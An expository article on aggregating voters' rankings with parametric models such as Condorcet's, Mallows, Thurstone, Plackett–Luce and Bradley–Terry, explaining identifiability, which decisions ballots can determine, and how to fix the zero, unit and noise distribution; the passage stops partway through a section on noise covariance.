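# Aggregating preferences with parametric ranking models: why identifiability matters for collective decisions

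## Voting as statistical inference: the models and the idea of identifiability

Preference aggregation turns the preferences of many people into one decision or one ranking. For example, a city may use residents' rankings to choose a transport plan, or a committee may use its members' rankings to choose whom to hire. The usual method is a voting rule, a fixed procedure for choosing a winner from the ballots. Another method is to use a statistical model. The analyst assumes that each option, or *alternative*, has a hidden numerical value and that each ballot is a noisy measurement of those values, then bases the decision on the values that best explain the ballots. Such models are called parametric because a short list of numbers, the parameters, determines the probability of every possible ballot.

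A model of this kind can have a problem that a plain count of votes does not. Two different lists of numbers may predict exactly the same ballots, and then no number of ballots can show which list is right. A model is *identifiable* if no two lists predict the same ballots.

### Condorcet's model and Kemeny's rule

The idea that votes are evidence goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, published it. Young (1994) explains the argument with a numerical example in *Optimal Group Decisions*. A hundred people choose between alternatives a and b, one of which is better, and each person picks the better one with probability 0.6. The vote is 55 to 45 for a. If a is better, the probability of that split is proportional to 0.6⁵⁵ × 0.4⁴⁵. If b is better, it is proportional to 0.4⁵⁵ × 0.6⁴⁵. The first number is about 58 times the second, so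 a is the better guess. Choosing the hypothesis under which the observed data are most probable is called *maximum likelihood estimation*.

Three alternatives are harder because majority preferences can form a cycle. In an example that Young takes from Condorcet, sixty voters judge which of three policies would cut crime most per dollar: hiring police (a), longer sentences (b) or training for ex-convicts (c). They prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Condorcet assumed that there is a true ranking and that every voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the other pairs. If the true ranking is a, b, c, then 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of the 180 pairwise judgements are correct and 80 are wrong, so the probability of the vote is proportional to p¹⁰⁰(1 − p)⁸⁰. If it is b, c, a, then 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 judgements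 are correct. This is the most for any of the six possible rankings, so b, c, a is the maximum likelihood estimate. The estimate does not depend on the value of p, as long as p exceeds one half.

The same calculation works for any number of alternatives and selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Condorcet made errors when there were more than three alternatives. The general solution came two centuries later, when Young showed that it coincides with a rule John Kemeny had proposed on other grounds, now known as *Kemeny's rule*. Ragain and Ugander (2019) point out in *Choosing to Rank* that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard with as few as four ballots, which means that no known method stays fast as the list of alternatives grows. Young (1988) observed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that finding the most likely ranking is a different problem from finding the alternative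 most likely to be best. Borda's rule, which gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it, sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative.

Other voting rules may also be maximum likelihood estimates, as Kemeny's rule is, each for its own kind of noise. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) covers the common rules, assuming that voters err independently and in the same way. Independence is needed because without it one can invent a noise model for any rule. Under these assumptions, every rule that gives points for positions is a maximum likelihood estimate. If w is the true winner, let the probability of a ballot be proportional to 2 raised to the number of points the ballot gives w. The probability of all the ballots together is then proportional to 2 raised to w's total score, so the most likely winner is the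 alternative with the highest score. The single transferable vote, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places in each round, is a maximum likelihood estimate of the ranking but not of the winner.

The Bucklin rule is not a maximum likelihood estimator in either sense. It works down the ballots one position at a time until a majority has listed some alternative. Conitzer and Sandholm give a batch of three ballots and a batch of four. The rule ranks a first on each batch, but b first on all seven ballots together. No maximum likelihood estimator can do this, because the likelihood of the combined ballots is the product of the two batches' likelihoods, and an outcome that maximises both factors maximises the product.

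These results are weaker than they may seem, because a noise model reverse-engineered from a voting rule need not describe any actual voter. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) treats a contrived noise model as a reason to look for a better rule. The statistical justification for a rule depends on the assumption about noise, which has to be defensible independently of the rule.

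### Random utility models

*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) describes two weaknesses in Condorcet's assumption. First, it uses one error rate for every pair, so voters confuse an excellent plan with a dreadful one as often as they confuse two that are nearly equal. Second, it treats each pair independently, so a single voter may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. With three alternatives, the probability of a circular preference is p(1 − p), or 24% when p is 0.6. The closely related Mallows model removes the second weakness by allowing only proper rankings, whose probability falls exponentially with the number of pairs they get wrong. It still represents only the order of the alternatives, not how far apart they are.

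A *random utility model* deals with both. Each alternative j has a fixed number uⱼ, its *utility*. A voter perceives Xⱼ = uⱼ + εⱼ, where εⱼ is random noise drawn independently for each alternative, and lists the alternatives from the highest X to the lowest. Circles cannot occur because the X's are points on a line. Mistakes are frequent when two utilities are close and become rarer as the gap grows. The modeler must still choose the distribution of the noise.

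Louis Thurstone's model of 1927 uses normally distributed noise. The difference between two normal variables is again normal, and from this *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) derives the formula for a pair:

Pr(i above j) = Φ( (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the variances of the noise, which are equal in the classical version. For a full ranking, the *Thurstone model* requires an integral over all the perceived utilities, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues knew of no closed formula for its maximum likelihood estimate.

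The *Plackett–Luce model* uses Gumbel noise, which is somewhat skewed and falls below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). Its formulas are simplest in terms of *strengths*, γⱼ = exp(uⱼ), which are always positive. If we number the alternatives in the order of the ballot, the probability of the ranking 1, 2, …, m is

γ₁/(γ₁ + … + γₘ) × γ₂/(γ₂ + … + γₘ) × … × γₘ₋₁/(γₘ₋₁ + γₘ)

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) describes the Plackett-Luce model as drawing balls from a bag. At each stage, one ball is drawn with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the balls still in the bag. The order in which the balls are drawn is the ranking.

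The proof that Gumbel noise leads to this formula treats the ballot as a race. If Xⱼ is uⱼ plus Gumbel noise, then exp(−Xⱼ) follows an exponential distribution with rate γⱼ. If these values are arrival times, the alternative with the highest utility arrives first. Each alternative arrives first with probability proportional to its rate, which gives the first factor of the formula. Exponential times have no memory, so after the first arrival the others race on as if from a fresh start, which gives the second factor, and so on.

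If three alternatives a, b and c have strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then a comes first with probability 0.5. With a in first place, the remaining strengths sum to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so b comes second with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and c comes last. The ranking a, b, c therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

| Ballot | Calculation | Probability |
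|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 | 0.300 |
| a, c, b | 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 | 0.200 |
| b, a, c | 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 | 0.214 |
| b, c, a | 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 | 0.086 |
| c, a, b | 0.2 × 0.5/0.8 | 0.125 |
| c, b, a | 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 | 0.075 |

With only two alternatives the Plackett–Luce model becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

Pr(i above j) = γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the utility difference. The table shows that the two models are consistent. Alternative a ranks above b in the first, second and fifth ballots, whose probabilities add up to 0.625, and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) is also 0.625. Ernst Zermelo had the formula in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). The psychologist Duncan Luce extended it to choices from larger sets in 1959. He also showed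 that it is the only model that satisfies a certain set of axioms, according to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017).

Luce's choice axiom, the model's central assumption, is also its best-known weakness. It requires the odds between two alternatives to stay the same whatever other alternatives are available. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, mention the standard counterexample of the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that differs only in color. The axiom keeps the car and the red bus at even odds, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the car's share drops from a half to a third even though the commuter's opinion of the car has not changed. Fang and colleagues attribute the model's continued popularity to its mathematical convenience.

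Plackett–Luce is convenient partly because two accounts of how people rank lead to the same formula. A voter may sense all the utilities once and sort them, or may pick a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, with fresh noise each time. Ragain and Ugander note that these procedures agree for Plackett–Luce but give different ranking models for other random utility models, so anyone who uses Thurstone's noise has to say which procedure voters follow.

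### Error or disagreement

So far, noise has represented voters' mistakes about something that is true for everybody. It can also represent real differences between voters. Young calls the first view "rationalist" and the second, which has dominated modern social choice theory, "relativist". The first view suits a central bank's board whose members all want growth but disagree about whether a rate cut would bring it. It poorly describes a town divided between a library and a swimming pool, where there may be no fact for the minority to be wrong about and the vote is a way to find a fair compromise.

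The formulas are the same under both readings, but the parameters mean different things. If the noise is error, uⱼ is the quality of alternative j, and the noise averages out in a large electorate. If the noise is disagreement, uⱼ describes how popular j is, and the spread around it is part of people's preferences. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) combines the two readings. Each voter in its model has personal utilities, which may differ from everyone else's, and reports them with added Gumbel noise. The share of the electorate that ranks one alternative above another is then an average of logistic functions, one for each voter.

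One ballot per person cannot separate these accounts. If 62.5% of voters put a above b, it may be that a is better and every voter has a 37.5% chance of getting it wrong, or that 62.5% firmly prefer a and the rest just as firmly prefer b. Both accounts give the same expected counts. Asking the same people again would help, because voters with firm preferences would repeat their answers while independent errors would vary, but elections seldom do this. The group must therefore choose between the accounts mostly from what it knows about the question it is voting on. Young shows that this choice matters less than one would expect for Kemeny's rule, because the rule also follows from a list of fairness conditions that do not refer to truth. Someone who fits a random utility model and acts on the estimated utilities has no such general justification to fall back on.

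### What ballots can and cannot determine

The *likelihood* of a parameter value is the probability that the model, with that value, assigns to the ballots actually cast. If voters are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of their ballots. The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the value that maximizes the likelihood. Suppose 1,000 voters compare a and b, and 625 choose a. If q is the probability of choosing a, the likelihood is q⁶²⁵(1 − q)³⁷⁵, which is largest at q = 0.625. In the Bradley–Terry model, q is a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, 5 and 3, or 50 and 30 all give q = 0.625.

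Full rankings also cannot distinguish a set of strengths from the same set scaled by a common multiplier, because every factor in the Plackett–Luce formula is a strength divided by a sum of strengths, and the multiplier cancels. With strengths 5, 3 and 2, the ballot a, b, c has probability 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.3, as before, and the other five probabilities in the table are also unchanged. Multiplying all strengths by 10 adds about 2.3 to each utility. As Azari Soufiani and colleagues note, such a shift leaves the likelihood unchanged for any set of ballots. This holds for normal noise too, because a ballot depends only on the order of the perceived utilities.

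Two parameter values are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible ballot the same probability. A model is *identifiable* if no two different parameter values are observationally equivalent. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) states the standard definition in terms of the map from parameter values to probability distributions, which must be one-to-one for the model to be identifiable. The Plackett–Luce model with unrestricted strengths is not identifiable. Zhao and colleagues make it identifiable by requiring the strengths to add up to 1. An alternative's strength then equals its probability of being ranked first, so different lists of strengths give different first-place probabilities.

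Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who gave identifiability its name, separated it from sampling error in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) by supposing that the analyst already knows the full probability distribution of the data, which no finite sample provides. Anything the analyst still cannot determine is an identification problem. In his example, demand and supply in a market both shift at random, and the analyst sees only prices and quantities. A prankster adds two thirds of the true demand equation to one third of the true supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. Every observation that fits the two true equations also fits the fake one. If its slope has the right sign and the model makes no further assumption about the random shifts, no amount of data can distinguish it from the true demand equation. The analyst can detect the fake if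 the model has more structure, such as an assumption that rainfall affects supply but has no direct effect on demand. Any mixture of the two equations would then include rainfall, which the true demand equation does not.

More ballots reduce sampling error, but they do not make an unidentified parameter identifiable. If the true probability of choosing a over b is 0.625, the observed share typically misses it by about 0.05 with 100 ballots, 0.005 with 10,000 and 0.0005 with a million. The estimated ratio of the two strengths therefore converges to 5 to 3, but even a million ballots cannot distinguish strengths of (0.5, 0.3) from (5, 3), which have the same ratio. This is why *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, places identification logically before estimation. If a parameter is not identified, no estimator can be counted on to approach its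 true value as the data grow. A narrow confidence interval does not show that a parameter is identified, because fixing the scale by convention can produce a narrow interval for a strength whose size the ballots never determined.

Some features of a parameter can be identified even when the parameter as a whole is not. In one of Koopmans's models, the data determine the relative importance of this year's and last year's income for demand but give no information about the effect of price. Similarly, the data determine the ratios of the alternatives' strengths but not their absolute size. The ratios are enough to identify the strongest alternative, so the unknown common multiplier is harmless when that is all the group wants to know. Ambiguity can be more serious in models with several blocs of voters, where equivalent parameter values can describe quite different electorates. Zhao and colleagues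 warn that conclusions drawn from the fitted values can then be wrong.

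## Deciding what the group needs to learn from the model

Ballots leave the common multiplier undetermined. A committee can ignore it if it only wants to hire the strongest candidate, but may not be able to ignore it if it wants to know how much better that candidate is. The group should therefore name the quantity its decision depends on before it fits any model.

Economists have similar advice, which Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls Marschak's Maxim, after Jacob Marschak. Many policy questions require only certain combinations of a model's parameters, and these are often much easier to identify than the separate parameters. For example, ballots can determine the difference between two utilities even though they determine neither utility.

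In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) apply statistical decision theory to voting. They specify a model with parameters θ, a set of possible decisions, and a *loss function* L(θ, d), which measures how bad decision d is when θ is the true parameter value. They point out that earlier work mostly estimated the parameters and returned the ranking they implied, which may not be the decision the group needs. With the same ballots and model, changing the loss function can change the decision.

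### Five targets

An agency that funds applications in order of merit until its money runs out needs the *true order* of the alternatives, while a committee with one job to fill needs only the *winner*. The winner is the top of the true order, but, as Young observed, the best guess at the winner may not be at the top of the best guess at the order.

Suppose that three voters report the ranking a, b, c and two report b, c, a. Take a Mallows model in which each pair that a ballot orders wrongly multiplies the ballot's probability by 0.8. If the true ranking is a, b, c, the five ballots contain four wrong pairs, fewer than under any other ranking, so a, b, c is the maximum likelihood estimate. The other ranking with a on top, a, c, b, implies nine wrong pairs. The two rankings with b on top imply five and six. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote, the chance that a is best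 is proportional to 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁹ = 0.544, and the chance that b is best is proportional to 0.8⁵ + 0.8⁶ = 0.590. Dividing by the total for all six rankings gives 41% for a and 44% for b. The most likely ranking therefore starts with a, but b is more likely to be the best alternative. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that this conflict almost surely disappears in a large electorate if the Mallows model is correct.

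*Average welfare* is the mean over voters of their utility for an alternative. If all voters share the same utilities and differ only through error, the alternative with the highest average welfare is the winner. If voters want different things, the average depends on how strongly each of them feels. Doubling both a voter's utilities and her noise doubles her influence on the average but leaves the distribution of her ballots unchanged, because she still perceives the alternatives in the same order. A later numerical example, using a model that allows for blocs, will show that two electorates can produce identical rankings even though a different alternative has the highest average welfare in each.

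The *size of a utility gap* matters when a choice has a cost. A town that already uses transport plan b may ask whether switching to plan a is worth the money. If the strengths of a and b are 5 and 3, the utility gap is ln(5/3), or about 0.51, and multiplying both strengths by the same number does not change it. But the gap is measured relative to the spread of the noise, while the town's costs are in euros. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, describes a case in which the gap can be converted to euros. Suppose that utility falls by α for every euro a voter pays, and that some ballots offer the same plan at different charges, so the analyst can estimate α. If α is 0.02, the switch is worth 0.51/0.02, or about €26 per voter. Halving the unit of utility doubles both the gap and α, so the answer is still €26.

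The same cancellation occurs when people choose individually from a menu and a policy changes the menu. In the standard logit model, which uses Gumbel noise, the average benefit in money is

(μ/α) × [ ln Σ exp(δ′ⱼ/μ) − ln Σ exp(δⱼ/μ) ]

where μ is the scale of the noise and δⱼ and δ′ⱼ are the utilities before and after the change. Multiplying μ, α and all the utilities by the same number has no effect on the result. Gao warns that the cancellation may fail once tastes vary from person to person. Percentage gains in utility are meaningless even in the simple model, because they depend on an arbitrary zero. Strengths of 5 and 3 give utilities of 1.61 and 1.10, so a is 46% better than b, while strengths of 50 and 30 make it 15% better. Gao's analogy is a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius and 3.6% in Kelvin.

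Finally, a council that suspects its town has two blocs of voters may want to divide the budget between them. It needs to know the *membership and wishes of blocs*: how large each bloc is, what it wants and perhaps who belongs to it. The council can't be certain who belongs to which bloc even if it knows all the model's parameters. Suppose that 60% of voters belong to a bloc whose members choose a over b with probability 0.9, and the rest belong to a bloc whose members do so with probability 0.2. A voter who chooses a then belongs to the larger bloc with probability 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87%.

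The council usually does not know the parameters, and there may be no blocs. An even split between two alternatives may come from random error or from two firm camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third explanation: everyone may be indifferent and choose only because the form requires an answer. The council might average out the noise in the first case, serve the camps separately in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Full rankings contain more information, but not always enough. Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce blocs is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. They point out that this result applies to a published analysis of an Irish election, which found four voting blocs from rankings of five candidates.

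The table lists what each target requires. The last column shows how far full rankings meet that requirement in a Plackett–Luce model with a single set of strengths.

| Target | Example of a decision | What the ballots must identify | Plackett–Luce model with one set of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| True order | Funding applications in order of merit | The sign of every utility difference | Identified |
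| Winner | Hiring one candidate | The alternative with the highest utility | Identified |
| Average welfare | Choosing the plan with the greatest total benefit | The order of the mean utilities, on a scale common to all voters | Identified only if all voters have the same utilities |
| Size of a utility gap | Paying to replace one plan with another | The utility difference, in the same unit as the cost | Identified only relative to the noise |
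| Blocs | Dividing a budget between camps | Each bloc's share and utilities, apart from the order in which the analyst lists the blocs | Not covered, because the model has no blocs |

### When a decision is identified

Let P(θ) be the distribution of ballots that the model predicts for the parameter value θ, and let d*(θ) be the decision with the smallest loss if θ is true. The decision is *identified* if, for all parameter values θ and θ′,

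P(θ) = P(θ′) implies d*(θ) = d*(θ′)

In other words, for each set of observationally equivalent values, at least one decision is best or tied for best at every value in the set. In Koopmans's terms, an analyst who knew the exact distribution of ballots could always work out a best decision.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same condition to inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They say that an application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if any two sets of goals that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same output. They also prove that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. Borda scores, for example, are averages of the shares of voters who prefer one alternative to another, so if those shares are not enough for a decision, Borda scores are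 not enough either.

Multiplying every strength by the same number adds a constant to every utility. Strengths of 5, 3 and 2 therefore predict the same ballots as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This leaves the parameters unidentified, but the winner is still identified because a comes first in both lists.

Suppose the town will adopt the best plan only if its utility is above zero. Plan a has a utility of 1.61 in the first list and −0.69 in the second, so this decision is not identified. If the strengths had to add up to 1, as Zhao and colleagues require, every strength would be below 1 and every utility below zero, so the town would reject every plan regardless of the ballots. *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2021) makes the general point that a restriction can be a harmless normalisation for one quantity of interest and not for another, so the analyst has to check each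 quantity separately. The town can solve the problem by adding "no plan" to the ballot, because its decision then depends on the difference between two utilities, which the ballots determine.

A similar distinction arises with a finite set of ballots, when several parameter values may fit equally well. In their 2012 paper on random utility models, Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that with Gumbel or normal noise, all the best-fitting values give the same order if none of them contains a tie. This is because the best-fitting values form a convex set, so every point on the straight line between two of them is also a best-fitting value. If one put a above b and another put b above a, some point on the line between them would tie a and b.

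### Why more ballots do not help

If a decision is not identified, some error is unavoidable. The argument has three premises.

1. The parameters influence the decision only through the ballots. The group sees the ballots and not θ, so θ matters only by making some sets of ballots more probable than others.
2. Two parameter values, θ₀ and θ₁, give the ballots the same distribution.
3. The two values call for different decisions, and no decision is best under both.

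Any rule based on the ballots therefore errs at least half the time in at least one of the two cases, however many people vote.

To prove this, take any rule, deterministic or randomized, that turns n ballots into a decision. Let q₀ be the probability that it picks a decision that is best under θ₀, and q₁ the probability that it picks one that is best under θ₁. The ballots have the same distribution under both values, so q₀ and q₁ don't depend on which value is true. No decision is best under both values, so q₀ + q₁ ≤ 1. The rule's error rate is 1 − q₀ if θ₀ is true and 1 − q₁ if θ₁ is true. These rates add up to at least 1, so the larger is at least 1/2.

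Saravanan and colleagues prove this *two-point bound* for anonymous comparisons of two alternatives. Their proof uses only the fact that the two distributions are equal, so it also applies to rankings. Tossing a coin between the two decisions achieves the bound. Always acting as if θ₀ were true gives an error rate of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is not. If there are j equivalent values and no decision is best for more than one of them, adding the error rates in the same way shows that at least one is 1 − 1/j or higher.

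Unlike a failure of identifiability, ordinary sampling error shrinks as more people vote. If each voter independently picks the better of two alternatives with probability 0.6, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time, and larger electorates do better still. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of disagreement that produce the same vote shares but call for different responses. Even with 512 answers to each question, a rule that used only these answers did little better than chance. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it does not show how often real groups face this problem.

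The bound concerns how often the group errs, not how much it loses by erring. If the wrong decision causes a loss of c in either case, the expected loss in the worse case is at least c/2, which hardly matters when the two plans are almost equally good. The premises also fail if the town has evidence besides the ballots, such as traffic counts, if a more informative ballot separates θ₀ from θ₁, or if a well-founded assumption excludes one of them. A group that thinks one value more probable can act on that belief, but its choice then depends on the belief rather than on the ballots.

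### Is accurate prediction enough?

For some targets, the group only needs a model that predicts new ballots well, which is how statisticians usually judge a model. First-place shares, majorities between pairs of alternatives and Borda scores are features of the ballot distribution, so a model that gets this distribution right gets them right too, whichever of the equivalent parameter values the analyst reports. Gao recommends such quantities as the safest for this reason. The true order and the winner are also safe if all voters share the same utilities and the noise has the same distribution for every alternative, because alternative a then beats alternative b more than half the time exactly when a has the higher utility.

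Observationally equivalent parameter values predict every ballot equally well by definition, so testing the model on held-out ballots cannot distinguish them, even if the fit is perfect. Accurate prediction therefore does not justify using the model to estimate average welfare, compare a utility gap with a cost, or describe blocs.

A group may know what share of people would choose each item from every possible menu of alternatives, and so be able to predict the result of any such choice, without knowing how many people hold each ranking. An analyst can remove this ambiguity by assuming that nobody holds certain rankings. In *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that, for m alternatives, the shares can always determine how many people hold each ranking only if the analyst allows at most (m − 2) × 2ᵐ⁻¹ + 2 rankings. With five alternatives, this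 is 50 of the 120 possible rankings. With nine, it is 1,794 of 362,880, so a council that wanted to find its blocs from such data would have to rule out more than 99.5% of possible rankings in advance.

Asking for full rankings would show the council how many people report each one. But if the reports contain noise, the council still has to work out which differences between them reflect blocs and which reflect error. Two mixture models that predict the same reports may divide those differences between blocs and error in different ways, and the council can't use predictive accuracy to choose between them.

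### Does a voting rule avoid the problem?

Another objection is that the group could do without the model. Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule need only the ballots, so there are no parameters to identify. This objection succeeds if the group values the rule as a fair procedure. The right decision is then whatever the rule selects, so it is the same for any two electorates that cast the same ballots.

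A voting rule can also find the true order and the winner without estimating the model's parameters. In the Plackett–Luce model with strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three alternatives beat a randomly drawn rival with probability 0.67, 0.49 and 0.34, so their expected Borda scores have the same order as their strengths. This is true for any strengths, because a stronger alternative has a better chance against every rival. With enough ballots, Borda's rule will recover the order.

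The success of the rule still depends on how voters make mistakes, even if nobody writes down a model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues compare Kemeny's winner with the alternative most likely to be best under two models of noise. The two agree in large electorates under the Mallows model, but they can still differ under a version of Condorcet's model in which the truth may contain a cycle. Kemeny's rule has a different advantage. If more than half the voters rank an alternative first, the rule always elects it. Choosing the alternative most likely to be best does not guarantee this. In the example with five ballots, three voters ranked a first, but b was more likely to be best. When the two conflict, a group has to decide whether it cares more about accuracy or about respecting a majority.

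Using a voting rule does not avoid the identifiability problem when the target is average welfare. The two-point bound applies to every rule based on the ballots, including rules that never compute a parameter. If two electorates produce the same ballots but different plans maximise their average welfare, Borda's rule behaves identically in both and is therefore unreliable in at least one. A rule that returns a winner or a ranking also does not reveal what blocs exist.

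It also does not measure the gap between the winner and the runner-up, so it cannot show whether switching plans is worth the cost. The town could put the cost on the ballot by asking residents to choose between plan b and plan a with a higher tax. The ballots would then show which option most residents prefer, but not whether the total benefit exceeds the cost. If two thirds of residents would each gain €10 after tax and one third would each lose €40, a majority would vote for the switch, even though residents would be almost €7 worse off on average.

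## Fixing the zero, the unit and the noise distribution

Once a group knows what it wants to learn, the analyst must choose a zero and a unit for the utilities and a probability distribution for the noise. Some of these choices are normalisations, which pick one of several equivalent parameter values without restricting what the model can predict. Others are assumptions about voters. A group that mistakes an assumption for a normalisation may make the wrong decision, with nothing in the ballots to reveal the error.

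### The zero

Adding the same number to every utility leaves the probability of every ballot unchanged, so the analyst can put the zero anywhere. Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2012) set the utility of one alternative to 0. Bradley and Terry required the strengths to add up to 1. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) require the utilities to average 0 in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, which uses people's comparisons of chatbots' answers.

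Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, analyse the rankings that 57 Spanish psychology students gave to four career areas. With industrial psychology set at 0, the estimated utilities are 0.99 for clinical, 0.30 for educational and −1.01 for academic psychology. If the four utilities had to average 0, each would fall by 0.07, and clinical psychology would still be 0.69 above educational. The negative number for academic psychology means only that students like it less than industrial psychology, not that they dislike it. The standard errors also depend on how the zero is set. The published ones, about 0.23, are for differences from industrial psychology, so a reader who wants to know whether students prefer clinical to educational psychology needs the standard error of the difference between those two.

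The choice of zero doesn't affect which alternative has the highest average utility, even if every voter has a different zero. Adding 10 to all of one voter's utilities raises the average for every alternative by the same amount. The zero does matter when a group compares utilities from separate ballots. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) studies how to train language models on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. In its model, any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the comparison. Similarly, a town that votes on parks one day and on roads the next can't conclude that it prefers a park with utility 2 to a road with utility 1. To compare them, it would need an alternative on both ballots, such as "spend nothing".

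### The unit

Let q be the scale of a voter's noise. In the Bradley–Terry model she chooses y over x with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(u_y − u_x)/q))

As Khorasani and colleagues note, choices identify only the utility gap divided by the noise scale. If a voter chooses y with probability 0.9, this ratio is ln 9, or about 2.20. She may have a gap of 2.20 and a noise scale of 1, or she may care half as much, with a gap of 1.10 and a noise scale of 0.5.

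When all voters share the same utilities and the same noise, the analyst can set q to 1 without losing anything. The only danger is comparing numbers from different models. The same 90% majority corresponds to a utility gap of 2.20 in the usual Bradley–Terry model, 1.81 in a Thurstone model whose noise has variance 1 for each alternative, and 1.28 in one where the difference between two noise terms has variance 1.

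When voters have different utilities, a common noise scale is an assumption about how to compare people. Suppose Ann chooses y with probability 0.9 and Ben chooses x with probability 0.8. If both have logistic noise with scale 1, Ann's utility gap is 2.20 in favour of y and Ben's is 1.39 in favour of x, so y has the higher average welfare. If Ben's noise scale is 2, his gap is 2.77 and x has the higher average. x overtakes y once Ben's noise scale is more than about 1.6 times Ann's. Observing more of their choices would not reveal this ratio, because each person's choice probabilities depend only on their utility gap divided by their noise scale.

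*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares methods for combining crowdworkers' judgements and notes that the usual Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models implicitly give all workers the same noise level. A more flexible version gives each worker v a factor γᵥ, so that v prefers i to j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γᵥ(sᵢ − sⱼ))), where the scores s are the same for all workers. If one worker chooses i over j 90% of the time and another does so 75% of the time, the first worker's γ is twice the second's.

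The data determine the ratio of the two workers' γ's only because the model gives both workers the same scores. If each had personal scores, the data would determine only the product of γ and the scores. The ratio could mean that the second worker is less reliable, or that the second worker is equally reliable but cares half as much. The first interpretation makes sense when the workers judge something with a correct answer, and it justifies giving more weight to consistent judges. In a vote about what people want, the same weighting would reduce a voter's influence because the analyst interpreted her answers as noisy.

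The assumption also appears when noise represents differences between people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes this interpretation for human judgements of language-model responses. Each annotator answers according to a fixed personal bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator answers. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the biases are independent and Gumbel distributed with the same scale. The unit is then the spread of opinion, which may be wider on one question than on another. A 60% majority may therefore reflect a larger gap on a question where opinions vary widely than on one where they vary little.

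*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains why asking for ratings instead does not solve the problem: people can use the same scale differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Shared reference points may help. In machine translation, for example, the organisers could show every judge one correct and one incorrect translation to mark the ends of the scale. It is harder to find a best and a worst transport plan that each have the same value to every resident.

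Prices can fix the unit for a single voter. Suppose she chooses y over x with probability 0.9 when the two cost the same, and with probability 0.75 when y costs €10 more. The log-odds fall from ln 9 to ln 3 (2.20 to 1.10). The extra €10 therefore offsets half of the utility gap between y and x, so the whole gap is worth €20 to her.

Khorasani and colleagues prove a general condition for this method to work. If the quantities (gap − known margin)/q are known for a set of comparisons, they determine q unless each alternative can be assigned a number so that the differences between the numbers reproduce all the margins. If the analyst has only the comparison with the €10 charge, assigning 10 to y and 0 to x reproduces the margin, so q remains unknown. With both comparisons, q is determined because the difference between the two numbers cannot be both 0 and 10.

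Prices do not determine how to compare Ann's preferences with Ben's, since an extra euro may matter more to whichever of them is poorer. A group may still adopt a common noise scale, or a common value for a euro, because that seems a fair way to give everyone a say. The group then has to defend its choice on ethical grounds.

### The covariance of the noise

So far the noise has been independent across alternatives, with the same variance for each. The general Thurstone model allows the variances to differ and the noise terms to be correlated. A covariance matrix Σ lists the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. If noise represents disagreement, an alternative's variance measures how widely opinions of it differ, which would interest a council that wants to avoid a divisive plan.

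Ballots depend only on differences between perceived utilities, and the variance of a difference is

Var(Xᵢ − Xⱼ) = σᵢᵢ + σⱼⱼ − 2σᵢⱼ

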